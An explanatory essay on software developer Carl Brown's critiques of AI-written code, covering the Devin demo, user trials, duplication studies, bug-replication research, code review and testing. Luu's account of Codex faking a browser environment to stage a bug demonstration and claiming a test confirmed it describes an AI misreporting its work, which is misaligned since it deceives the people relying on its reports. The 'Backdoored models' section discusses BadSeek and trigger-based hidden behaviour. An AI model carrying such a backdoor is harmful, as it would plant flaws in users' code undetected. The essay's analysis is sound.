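# Carl Brown's warnings about AI-generated code, software quality and security

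## 2024: Brown's view of existing software and his first tests of AI-written code

Carl Brown is a software developer who runs Internet of Bugs, a YouTube channel about programming careers, software quality, bugs and AI. He has worked for more than 37 years at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various start-ups, according to freeCodeCamp, a programming education organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. On the channel and in a newsletter he wrote in early 2025, Brown argues that software was already full of defects before AI wrote any of it, and that AI-written code released without proper checks adds bugs, security holes and maintenance work. He uses AI coding tools himself, and his criticism is of unchecked code and inflated claims rather than AI coding in general.

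There are two broad kinds of AI coding tools. A coding assistant suggests or writes code while a developer directs the work. A coding agent plans, edits files, runs programs and repeats these steps with little human direction. Brown's best-known video, from April 2024, is about an agent.

### From written code to release

Suppose a web shop wants its customers to be able to look up an order. A developer writes a page that takes an order number and displays the order, tries it on her own computer, sees that it works, and proposes the change to her team. Then comes code review: someone other than the author checks the change before the team accepts it. The reviewer notices that the page never checks whose order it is displaying. Anyone who alters the number in the address bar can read a stranger's name and home address. This is a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can use to gain access,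 take data or cause damage. (Note that the page "worked" the whole time.)

After the author adds the missing check, automated tests run. Some test one piece of code alone. Integration tests check whether the login, the order database and the new page work together. Many teams then try the change on a "staging" server, a copy of the site used for testing, before they release it to "production", the site that customers use. They hope these steps will catch any regression, a fault in something that worked before the change.

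Code can pass all of this and still cost money later. Suppose the developer, in a hurry, types the delivery charge straight into the new page instead of having the page read it from the shop's price settings. Customers see the right total until the charge goes up a year later. A colleague then updates the settings, but the page keeps showing the old charge until somebody works out why. Technical debt is the usual name for the later work that hasty or poor code makes necessary. Maintainability is how easily people can understand, fix and change existing code. Demonstrations don't show either, and ordinary tests mostly miss both.

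AI tools speed up the writing of code, but Brown cares about whether they speed up the rest of the work. In *April 7th, 2025*, an issue of his newsletter, Brown (2025) wrote, "How fast you write your code is no measure of quality or competency." He was responding to a report that AI had written 95% of the code at about a quarter of the start-ups then in the Y Combinator investment programme. He wanted to know how many of those companies would survive.

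### Software before AI

In early 2024, Brown posted one of the earliest videos on Internet of Bugs, a two-minute piece called "Software is bad, and it's been getting worse. But it's still worth doing." A large example came on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Brown responded with a 24-minute video on development techniques that, in his view, could have prevented the outage. The day after the outage, Cognition, whose agent Devin he had criticised that spring, published a post on how Devin could help.

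The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence for half of Brown's premise. A professional vendor sent out one bad update through its normal channels, and businesses and critical systems went down. The outage does not support the other half, that software has been getting worse, because a single event cannot establish a trend.

In his newsletter of 10 March 2025, Brown objected to a common way of giving programs secrets such as database passwords and access keys for cloud services. Many developers use environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and web frameworks commonly load these from a plain text file called `.env`. The "twelve-factor app", an influential list of rules for building web services, recommends this use of environment variables. Brown argued that the practice puts secrets in a place attackers know how to find and in a format they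 know how to read.

The attacker Brown has in mind is an automated tool that tries common mistakes on huge numbers of sites and collects any passwords it finds, not a state-sponsored group working by hand on one chosen network with unknown flaws. He says one group compromised 110,000 sites this way on Amazon's cloud platform alone. Some viewers had replied that the twelve-factor rules never require a `.env` file. Brown answered that the environment is a bad place for secrets however they get there, because environment variables weren't designed to hold data securely. The 110,000 figure supports his account of mass harvesting, but it is weaker evidence for his reply to viewers because it doesn't separate sites that exposed a file from sites that leaked the variables some other way.

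In the same newsletter, Brown complains about staging servers, asking how teams are supposed to follow the twelve-factor rule that staging should be as similar to production as possible. Realistic tests need realistic data, but copying customer records into a test system puts those customers' privacy at risk. Teams that test e-mail notifications on realistic data must also make sure that no real customer receives one. Staging therefore always differs from production, and some bugs appear only in production, where Brown says developers sometimes have to debug them.

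None of this involves AI, but it matters for the later argument because AI-written code would have to pass the same checks, which already missed problems.

### The Devin demonstration

On 12 March 2024, Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser, as "the first AI software engineer". In the announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, chief executive Scott Wu (2024) wrote that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source projects, where the previous best was 1.96%. He also wrote that the company had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work, "and it could do those too". A video showed one such job.

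Brown's first reaction to Devin was fairly friendly. He titled a short video "No, Devin is not a Software Engineer. but it *is* really cool." In April he published "Debunking Devin", a 25-minute video that went through the Upwork video in detail. It received about 540,000 views, more than twice as many as anything else on his channel.

He started with the customer's request, an Upwork post about a public repository (a project's shared folder of code) containing computer vision models that detect road damage. The customer wanted to run the models and asked for detailed instructions for doing so on a rented server in Amazon's cloud, along with an estimate. Cognition left out the request for instructions. It gave Devin only the opening sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out", according to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*.

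Devin then wrote code, fixed the errors it ran into, ran the model and compiled a report on the results. The customer had not asked for any of this. The repository's README, the instruction file that accompanies most projects, already explained how to run the models with the project's own scripts. Brown followed these old instructions and found that they still worked after a one-line change.

Most tellingly, the files Devin repaired on screen were not in the customer's public repository, although it appeared to be fixing the customer's code. Some of the errors were also of a kind that a human programmer would hardly make. If only Devin had been working in that workspace, it must have created the files, including the errors. This is an inference from a video, but it is hard to see what else could explain it. Brown wrote in February 2025 that the discovery had surprised him, because he had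 thought it perfectly reasonable to expect a language model to debug real code.

He also objected to the code itself. Devin wrote its own low-level loop for reading a file, although the language's standard library already does this. One of its commands took the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five, so half the command did nothing.

The messages visible in the demonstration run from 15:24 to 21:41, which prog.world's *Devin AI* calculated as a little over six hours, while Brown needed about half an hour. This often-repeated comparison is weaker than it looks, because Brown did the job the customer had described while Devin did a different and larger one. The clock times also include any time Devin spent waiting for a person.

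The superfluous code is real evidence about code quality. A customer who accepted it would have had to maintain a custom file reader for no benefit. The demonstration also showed that visible activity can be a poor guide to useful work. Tangermann quotes Brown on this in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*: "All of this stuff makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work." A test suite would not have exposed these problems, since the program ran and the errors were gone by the end, so someone had to compare the result with the request.

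Cognition deserves some defence on other points. Human programmers spend much of their day fixing their own recent mistakes, and an agent that can do the same has a useful ability. Wu's post accurately said that Devin "writes and debugs code" in the job; the false impression came from the video. The misread assignment doesn't show that Devin misunderstood, because people at Cognition had cut out the part that mattered. Brown called the result "kind of impressive". He used the word "lie" only for the company's promise that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work, which the video did not show.

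A single demonstration also cannot show how often Devin fails. Cognition picked the job, and an on-screen search for "road damage" suggests that it looked for a suitable one. Devin was open only to selected users, and Brown had no access, so he could not try a second task. Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann reports that Cognition replied to Brown's criticism.

### The Answer.AI trial

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month, and people outside the company could finally test it. In his newsletter of 10 February 2025 Brown pointed readers to two accounts by paying users. One was *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, by a Stanford researcher who had used the agent to help prepare a software release. The other, by three members of the research lab Answer.AI, has the numbers. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave the agent 20 tasks from their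 own work and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Sorting their task list by type gives this:

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin did well at moving data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet. The task took about an hour but needed only a few minutes of a person's attention. Devin also built a small program to check the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn, following instructions that a team member sent from his phone.

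Devin spent over a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does not allow this, and invented features that Railway does not have. The team marked this task inconclusive rather than a failure. Devin also produced a colour theme for a website that looked finished but did nothing, since the colours on display were the defaults. One team member spent several hours trying to get a Devin-written feature to work, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. In another project, Devin added a new software package for a job that an existing package already did, along with a testing tool the project did not use. Changes like these add small amounts of technical debt, because each is harmless at first but gives developers more to update and understand later.

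The lack of any successes with existing code fits Brown's worry fairly well, because most professional programming involves changing existing software. But five modification tasks are very few, and three of them failed because of problems with nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks that Answer.AI relies on and many developers have never used. The team also chose the tasks and graded the results themselves, and they knew about the dispute, since a footnote calls Brown's video a decisive debunking of the Upwork demonstration.

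Husain and colleagues' three successes in 20 tasks amount to 15%, very close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published for SWE-bench ten months earlier. The comparison is loose, because the tasks were different and the product had changed in between. Still, anyone who had taken Cognition's benchmark figure at face value would have expected roughly this result, even though the company's demonstrations and slogan suggested better performance.

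The team's main complaint was that they could not predict which tasks would succeed. Users can work around even frequent failures if they know where to expect them, but when failures look random, somebody has to check everything, which uses up the time saved. Whitaker found the tasks Devin could manage "so small and well-defined that I may as well do them myself". The team gave up Devin's autonomy and went back to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI coding assistant, where a developer can correct the course at every step.

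Another early customer came to view Devin more favorably. In December, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI spent $212 testing it on ten tasks, described in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly at another. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he called the $500 a month a good investment and had also subscribed for his personal projects. He compared Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, with a limit of about five because a person still has to finish each one's work. He also reported that it kept failing as soon as a task became slightly more complex. His experience is probably the best evidence to set against the Answer.AI result. An agent that often fails can still be worth its price if a competent person has time to review its output and does so.

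These figures describe Devin as it was in 2024 and early 2025. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, used Devin to develop and run the program that factored RSA-260, the largest number anyone has publicly factored from a well-known set of code-breaking challenges.

### Brown's own tests of 2024

Brown also tested models on programming tasks on camera. After the CrowdStrike outage, he had four AIs each use Python to build an HTTP server, which answers a web browser's requests for pages. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, he tested it and compared it with the models from his earlier videos. It was a new kind of model that worked through a problem at length before answering.

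Brown gave his verdict in the title of a longer video, "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that." Earlier in the year, he had claimed in another video's title that a coding AI such as Devin could "NEVER" take over the jobs of mid-level and senior engineers. The two titles do not strictly contradict each other, since a profession can change without those engineers losing their jobs. But Brown is more credible for having publicly said something he did not want to say.

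Cognition tested OpenAI's new o1-preview model inside Devin. According to its *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, o1-preview more often found the root cause of an error where GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would treat a symptom. It also backtracked more and was less often confidently wrong. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but treating symptoms is the right weakness to look at, given the Upwork affair.

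In February 2025 Brown reviewed SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,400 real Upwork tasks for which freelancers had been paid $1 million in total. He called it better than any other coding benchmark he had seen, but two gaps troubled him. As far as he could tell, it did not check whether a model's fix had broken another part of the program. The prompts also included all the clarifications that the original freelancers had needed to get from the customer themselves. The second gap recalls the Devin video, where the job went wrong before any code was written. Five months after o1's release, Brown wrote that he had yet to hear of a language model that was very good at debugging.

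## Early 2025: duplicated code, technical debt and security

In several issues of his newsletter from February to April 2025, Brown considered what problems AI-written code causes for the people who have to maintain it, a question his on-camera tests could not answer.

### Brown's measure of efficiency

On 13 March 2025, Reuters reported that tens of thousands of software engineers at the bank JPMorgan Chase had become 10% to 20% more productive with the bank's own coding assistant. The figure came from the bank's chief information officer, Lori Beer. In his newsletter of 17 March, Brown objected that nobody had defined "efficiency". He didn't know how to measure it himself, but he did write down what a measurement would have to include:

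efficiency = (tasks accomplished − technical debt incurred) / time elapsed

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers:

| | Tasks | Debt | Hours | Tasks per hour | Brown's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| With an assistant, moderate debt | 120 | 30 | 100 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| With an assistant, heavy debt | 120 | 40 | 100 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

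In both rows with the assistant, the team finishes 20% more tasks. On Brown's measure, moderate debt cancels that gain and heavy debt leaves the team worse off than before. An assistant that adds 20 units of tasks leaves the team better off only if it adds fewer than 20 units of debt.

The subtraction makes sense only if tasks and debt have a common unit, which Brown doesn't supply. Hours are the obvious choice. A task would count as the hours it normally takes, and debt as the hours somebody will later spend because of how the team did the task. But those later hours depend on what happens to the code, so the team can only forecast the debt when it writes the code. The delivery charge that the web shop's developer typed into her page creates no later work if the shop scraps the page before the charge goes up. For the same reason, Brown can approve of unread AI code for prototypes that developers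 throw away.

Brown himself proposed working it out in retrospect, by tracing every bug, and the time spent fixing it, back to the code that caused it. He had never seen a serious, thorough attempt to do this. He argued that JPMorgan certainly couldn't have done it, because its engineers had not used the assistant long enough for all the bugs to surface. He thought the announcement was probably "investor-directed happy talk".

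I think a fair reading is that the bank had not shown a gain in efficiency, which is different from there being no gain.

The same lack of data weakens Brown's prediction that companies relying heavily on AI-generated code "will have a lot of debt to clean up". He added that they might never admit it, which makes the prediction hard to refute, because the companies' silence would also be consistent with it.

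### Duplicated code

Brown relied mostly on GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code, for evidence that the debt was real. On 24 February, drawing on its latest report, he explained that an AI asked for code doesn't check whether the project already contains code that does the job. It writes a new version "with its own new quirks". Over time the project fills up with unrelated solutions to similar problems, "which means the bugs can really multiply". Brown wrote that he was ashamed not to have thought of this before.

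Suppose an AI assistant writes separate delivery-charge calculations for a web shop's order page, invoice and confirmation e-mail, and all three omit the surcharge for islands. When a customer complains about the order page, a developer fixes the calculation there, but the invoice and e-mail are still wrong. If all three had called one shared function, one fix would have corrected them all.

A code clone is a block of code that repeats another instead of reusing it. GitClear counts both clones and "moved" lines, because developers typically move code when they gather it into something reusable. Its first report on AI (GitClear, 2024) covered 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023. The headline concerned churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Copilot Research Finds 'Downward Pressure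 on Code Quality'* (2024) reported that GitClear projected churn would double. DevClass highlighted a plausible cause from the same study, which was that assistants suggested code to add but never code to update, move or delete.

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), the report Brown was discussing, extended the data to 211 million changed lines, up to December 2024. Its title page reports four times as much cloning. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), the write-up Brown recommended, reports that blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code rose eightfold during 2024. Copy-pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. The blog post *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code quality* (2025) reports that moved lines fell 44% in one year, to below 10% of changes.

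These are trends over time, and the reports did not compare AI-written lines with human ones. Other changes in the software industry between 2020 and 2024 may have contributed. A week earlier, Brown had written about companies over-hiring during the pandemic and then cutting back, and a wave of new projects by new staff could produce more added code and less tidying. The reports also measured a different kind of duplication from the one Brown described. Counting repeated lines finds copied blocks, but it mostly misses duplication such as three delivery calculations that do the same thing in different code.

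GitClear later got better data. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to measure how much each developer used AI, over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Harding, who runs GitClear, acknowledged that all its earlier findings had been long-term correlations. Regular AI users produced 4.1 times as many copy-pasted lines as non-users, but also 4.2 times as much output, so duplication per unit of output was practically the same. Churn differed by more than output did, at 87 lines a week for regular users and 9 for non-users.

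On duplication alone, that counts against Brown's argument, because his formula gives a higher efficiency if debt grows no faster than tasks. But Harding doubts that AI caused most of the difference in output, because senior engineers and start-up developers use AI more and write more code anyway. Regular users produced about 25% more than they had a year earlier. Harding also suspects that these experienced developers notice and remove duplicated code, in which case less careful users would leave more behind.

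GitClear's newest study, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose 81% from its pre-AI level, though the rise has slowed, and code movement fell 70%. Changes to code more than a year old fell 74%. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause became 47% more common. This is a nasty form of debt because a maintainer later has to work out which error handling serves a purpose.

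Only a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes) were AI-assisted. If the other three quarters had kept their old rate of duplication, and commits were of similar size, the AI-assisted ones would have needed more than four times the old rate to explain the whole 81% rise. That fits badly with Harding's January result. Perhaps many AI-assisted commits are unlabelled, or they are much larger than the rest, or something besides AI contributed to the rise. An 81% rise over several years is also hard to reconcile with an eightfold rise in 2024 alone, unless GitClear changed its method or sample. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain.

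### GitClear's commercial interest

In the same newsletter as his formula, Brown dismissed an article on measuring technical debt by Sonar, a code-checking software company. He complained that Sonar's definition of debt amounted to the output of the tool it was trying to sell. He then cited two articles about GitClear's research as reasons to expect AI code to do badly.

GitClear has the same kind of interest. On its product page, *Code quality metrics based on 2024 breakthrough AI research*, it invites customers to "sniff out tech debt in existing code" and offers a duplicated-code percentage. Readers must give contact details for marketing to get the full 2025 report, as Brown did warn his subscribers. GitClear (2025) also listed ways to frame the study, including "The year that copy/paste won".

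Still, the objection doesn't apply equally to everything GitClear publishes. Another researcher could count copied and moved lines, but inferring "debt" from those counts requires outside evidence. LeadDev points to some, in academic research that links higher defect rates to clones that developers have to change together. That research applies to the delivery calculations, but not to every repeated block. Harding's January paper also counts in GitClear's favour because it reported large benefits after two years of gloomy findings, although a company that sells measurements of AI use can profit from good news as well.

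GitClear's reporting of other research is less reassuring. According to LeadDev, Google's 2024 DORA report on software delivery associated a 25% increase in AI use with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. GitClear's framing notes describe what is apparently the same finding as an 8% increase in defects, and Harding puts it at roughly 15%.

Sellers of AI tools have the opposite incentive. GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran its own randomized trial and reported that developers using Copilot wrote more readable, reliable and maintainable code. Brown's suspicion of vendors is sensible, but he applied it more strictly to Sonar than to the company whose results he liked.

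### Old bugs in new code

Brown also argued that models learn individual mistakes from their training code. He wrote on 24 March that where much of the code on the internet is wrong, it seems to be "a coin flip whether the AI gets it right". His source was the study *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers took 546 real bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection from open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave a model the code that came before the faulty line and asked it to continue. They then compared the first line it wrote with the original faulty line and the later fix. In one case, a programmer needed data from two objects, `p1` and `p2`, but had taken it from `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

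On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. Nearly half the lines resembled neither closely enough to count. The table shows how many of the bug-like lines were exact copies of the historical bug. DeepSeek-R1, the same kind of model as o1, was added to the main group of seven.

| Model | Released | Bug-like lines | Exact copies | Share |
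|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 184 | 152 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 178 | 91 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 154 | 59 | 38% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 2023 | 147 | 42 | 29% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 2024 | 115 | 27 | 23% |
| CodeGen-350M | 2022 | 145 | 26 | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 2024 | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 178 | 65 | 37% |

Brown quoted a figure of 44.44% for the share of the models' bugs that were identical to the historical ones. This is a share of the bugs, not of everything the models wrote. It also doesn't match the paper's own results for the seven main models, which give about 40% when pooled and about 37% when their percentages are averaged.

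GPT-4o's 83% probably reflects memorisation, because Defects4J is old and well known and its bugs are in public project histories. When Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which it was less likely to have seen in training, exact copies fell to 117 of 567 bug-like lines, or 21%. But the split between fix-like and bug-like lines remained nearly even, so memorised bugs can't fully explain it.

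The coin-flip result has limitations. The researchers compared text without running the code, so a correct line in unusual wording could land in the wrong category. Ten volunteers agreed with the automatic sorting in 84% of the cases they checked. The study had no human comparison group, and all 546 lines were ones a human had got wrong the first time. The models did worse on these lines than on ordinary ones. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly in 12% of the bug-prone cases and 30% of the normal ones.

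By December 2026 the newest of the seven main models is more than two and a half years old, and the oldest more than four. The test also resembles autocomplete much more than the work of a coding agent. So the 44% is weak evidence about current tools. Another result may be more relevant today. The researchers had models produce several candidate lines and picked one by majority vote, by asking a model to choose, or with a model trained for the purpose. About half of the chosen fix-like or bug-like lines were still bug-like. These bugs had all appeared in official releases, so the projects' existing tests might not have caught them.

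### Backdoored models

On 24 February Brown also discussed backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that, unlike the bugs described so far, somebody adds on purpose. He had read a blog post about "BadSeek", a demonstration in which the author gave an open coding model hidden malicious behaviour. Brown was most scared that it seemed impossible to tell the altered model from the clean one. Programmers usually compare two versions of a program with a "diff", a list of the lines that changed. A diff of two models would list changed numbers, and nobody can tell from those what the change will do. Brown saw "pretty much no chance at present" of detecting the backdoor that way.

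It reminded him of a 1984 talk by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions the machine can run. Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler could detect when it was translating the login program and insert a backdoor. It could also detect when it was translating a new compiler and insert both tricks into that. Somebody could then read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a compromised system.

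Brown thought the compiler case was less hopeless because a developer can examine the machine instructions a compiler produces, a skill he had often relied on himself. This works only "if you thought to look", but he knew of no equivalent for finding a backdoor inside a language model. He therefore questioned the use of AI for any security-related work, including "open-weight" models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Running a model locally avoids sending the user's data elsewhere, but it does not remove a backdoor already in the model.

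The comparison is slightly unfair to language models because Brown inspects the compiler's output in Thompson's case but the model itself in BadSeek's. A coding model outputs source code, which is much easier to read than machine instructions, so a reviewer has a decent chance of spotting a backdoor in it.

But inspecting a model's output takes more work than inspecting a compiler's with Brown's method. A compiler normally produces the same result from the same source, so one careful inspection can be enough for that program. A model can give different answers to the same request, and a backdoored model might produce safe code until it receives a particular kind of request. Clean samples therefore prove little about the next piece of code, and somebody has to review every piece. If the model is used to review code, the backdoor may only make it omit a warning, leaving no suspicious code in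 its output to find.

In the 17 March issue, Brown mentioned a new paper on detecting backdoors in models that made him feel "a little bit better (just a little bit, though)". He was still far more worried about what a malicious person, or an incompetent employee at an AI company, could make a model do than about models becoming self-aware.

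## Mid-2025 to early 2026: who checks the code and who answers for it

Duplicated code, copied bugs and backdoors raise the question of who has to read the code an AI writes. Brown's answer depends on what will happen to that code.

### Vibe coding and the throwaway prototype

Vibe coding means building software by prompting an AI and accepting its code without reading it. In the 17 March 2025 issue of the *Internet of Bugs Newsletter*, Brown wrote that he was not a fan of it "for anything you expect to run more than once". A week later he described one use he found "quite a timesaver".

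Programmers call this a spike, a quick experimental program written only to find out how something works. Brown keeps prompting the AI, ignoring the code, until the program does what he wants. Then he takes the code out of the AI tool, studies how it works, reproduces the relevant parts in his real project and throws the rest away.

Suppose the web shop's developer wants to show customers where their parcels are, using a courier's online service she has never worked with. An AI writes a few hundred lines of code and gets a map running in an hour. She reads the code to learn how to request data from the courier's service. Instead of releasing it, she writes thirty lines of her own that fit the shop's existing error handling.

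Brown describes copying and pasting the useful parts of ordinary spikes, but with AI-written ones he also describes dissecting the code, so that a person understands everything that enters the project. The exception is therefore quite narrow, because AI-written code can go unread only until it is about to be used in the project.

"More than once" isn't quite the right test, though, because a script that deletes the wrong customer records does damage the first time it runs. Prototypes also often stay in use, since a manager who sees the map working may not understand why the developer wants another day to rewrite it.

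Brown also complained that people had begun to call any AI-written code "vibe coding". The distinction matters for the Y Combinator start-ups whose code was 95% AI-written. He guessed that their developers were using an editor with AI auto-completion, which he found far less impressive than the press coverage suggested, but he didn't know whether Y Combinator's chief executive had meant this. If Brown was right, a person saw each suggestion before accepting it.

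In the same issue Brown pointed to a vibe-coded recipe app, launched by a Y Combinator partner, that gave users a recipe for cyanide ice cream. The example is weak evidence about AI-written code, because the code may have run as intended. The more obvious failure was in testing, since nobody had tried enough silly or hostile requests before the launch.

### The reviewer as a "reverse centaur"

In February 2025 Brown raised a problem, the "reverse centaur", which suggests that the usual remedy for unread code, making somebody review it, may not be enough. He was responding to headlines about AI making its users dumber. He took this problem seriously but dismissed most of the headlines, recalling that his grandmother had complained that television would rot people's brains and that Socrates had worried about writing.

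In this metaphor, a centaur is a person in charge of a powerful machine, and a reverse centaur is a person with the machine in charge. The writer Cory Doctorow, whose definition Brown linked to, gives the example of Amazon warehouse workers who must pick and pack at a pace set by machines. Brown's version is closer to an autopilot. The automated system runs until it meets something it can't handle, then hands the problem to a person "with very little warning and the clock ticking", a situation in which people do badly.

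Brown was writing about automation in general, but the idea carries over to code review. Suppose a coding agent rebuilds the web shop's checkout overnight:

1. In the morning a reviewer finds a proposed change of 3,000 lines. She had no part in the design, so she first has to work out what it is.
2. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reading would take ten hours. The agent needed one hour to write the code, and two more changes arrive before lunch.
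3. Most of the code is fine, which makes it harder to stay alert.
4. One line fetches an order without checking whose order it is. Nothing marks it as the hard part, and all the tests pass.
5. Her manager wants the new checkout live today, so she skims the rest and approves it.

The machine sets the code reviewer's pace, as in Doctorow's warehouse, and she gets the difficult judgement late, as the pilot does in Brown's autopilot example. In one respect she is worse off than the pilot, because no alarm sounds when the difficult moment comes.

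The reviewer does have one big advantage, because code doesn't have to be reviewed immediately. She can send back a change of 3,000 lines and ask for ten small ones, if her employer lets her. Brown thought the headlines exaggerated the danger, and wrote that people needed to work out how to help humans handle the exceptions. So the reverse centaur is a good argument against reviewing at the agent's pace, but not a good reason to give up review altogether.

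The agent may also supply the evidence that the reviewer relies on. The programmer Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something still felt wrong, so Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake a demonstration of the bug.

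A reviewer with two more changes waiting would probably have accepted that video. Brown had noticed a milder case in March 2025, in a video of the agent Manus converting a data file to a spreadsheet, which would have been a $10 freelance job. The agent wrote a script that produced a file, but Brown saw no attempt to check whether the answers in the file were right.

### What the tests have to cover

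If reviewers miss problems, tests have to catch more of them, so it matters that the SWE-Lancer benchmark appeared to Brown to have no check for regressions. The benchmark's tasks all came from one company, Expensify. According to Brown, OpenAI hired professional programmers to write automated acceptance tests, which check whether the requested change works. He counted this as progress because some earlier benchmarks could use only tasks that already came with unit tests, which test one piece of code alone.

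But an acceptance test can miss damage elsewhere in the code. Suppose an agent adds gift wrapping to the shop's checkout. The acceptance test orders a wrapped parcel and passes. Refunds are now wrong because the refund code doesn't include the wrapping fee. No test checks refunds, so the benchmark would record a success despite the regression.

An end-to-end acceptance test would catch some of the damage in the code it runs. But a score that counts only whether the requested change works is weak evidence that a team can release the code without further checks.

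In February 2026 freeCodeCamp published an interview with Brown that calls integration testing the ultimate developer skill. His newsletters from a year earlier help to explain this emphasis. Criticizing the twelve-factor rules, Brown argued that developers who think about their app in isolation from the system it belongs to leave themselves open to all kinds of errors and vulnerabilities. He wanted them to stop treating everything around their app as "someone else's problem".

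He gave the example of changing a service that other services depend on. Brown prefers to test and release the new versions together. Each service checks the other's version number when they connect, and does not continue if it is not the expected one. He considers it much more work, and much more likely to cause bugs, to make every dependent service work with both the old and the new version.

A refusal like that is a simple case of code failing well. The phrase appears in the freeCodeCamp notes, which link to a January 2026 essay by Doctorow for a quotation about it. Brown had told Doctorow beforehand that he would use it. If the web shop's payment provider stops responding, a checkout that fails well keeps the basket, charges nobody twice and shows the customer what happened. A checkout that fails badly may look identical in every demonstration where the provider responds.

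Doctorow's essay treats code as a liability. A company benefits from what its code does, but it has to run, repair and defend that code for as long as anybody uses it. On this view, an AI that writes ten times as much code gives the company ten times as much to look after. Brown's efficiency formula follows the same logic. A useful feature can be well worth its upkeep, so more code isn't bad in itself, but by this reasoning lines of code are a poor measure of success.

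The freeCodeCamp notes also link to two lists of false beliefs common among programmers, one about people's names and one about time. A developer who believes that every customer has a first name and a surname will write a form that rejects people who have only one name. Her test will use two names and pass, and a colleague with the same belief will approve both the form and the test. Only an input that neither of them thought of will reveal the bug. Fuzzing looks for such inputs by feeding a program many unusual ones to make it fail, and the notes link to two pieces on language models being good at it.

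### Luu's case for testing without review

Luu takes the argument for testing much further than Brown does and would let testing replace human review. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small processor design company. Centaur had roughly 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers, and about 1,000 machines that generated and ran tests around the clock. It did not review code by default, had no unit tests, and wrote almost no tests by hand. According to Luu, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

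About 80% of the machines ran newly generated random tests. The rest reran old tests that had once found a bug. The full collection of old tests took three months to run, and designers ran a selection that took about ten minutes before submitting a change. Luu considers the standard practice of running one fixed set of tests on every change very inefficient, because a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than the same test run a thousand times.

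In the web shop, for example, a fixed test of the page with the typed-in delivery charge checks for today's charge and passes until the charge goes up. A randomized test that sets a new charge before each order, and checks that the total follows it, fails almost immediately. A similar test could log in as random customers, request random orders and report any case where a customer sees a stranger's address. But somebody first has to write down the rule that customers may see only their own orders. Without that rule, the test would not count the exposed address as a failure, and random inputs would mostly find crashes.

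This kind of testing takes a lot of effort. Half of Centaur's engineers were testers, and the designers spent about 10% of their time in a "freeze", hunting bugs instead of adding features. Testing therefore took about 55% of the total effort, leaving about 45% for development. Luu calculates that without testing, the company could have put 2.2 times as much effort into development.

Luu tells people who find unreviewed code too risky that their reviewed code is already worse. He estimates that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur did. This is a strong argument against the view that review is what keeps software reliable, though the figures are one former employee's estimates. Centaur also had specialists who spent their whole careers on testing, which Luu thinks was probably the biggest difference from a typical software company.

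Luu says he has since tried the method on every kind of software that people told him it couldn't work for, and that it worked each time. He has heard many versions of the objection that processors have unusually precise specifications, while nobody has written down everything a web shop should do.

A harder problem is that although Centaur skipped code review, the designer who wrote a piece of logic understood it and could ask a colleague to look at anything tricky. With vibe coding, perhaps nobody has ever understood the code. Centaur's record therefore supports skipping review of code that a competent person wrote more than it supports shipping code that no person has read.

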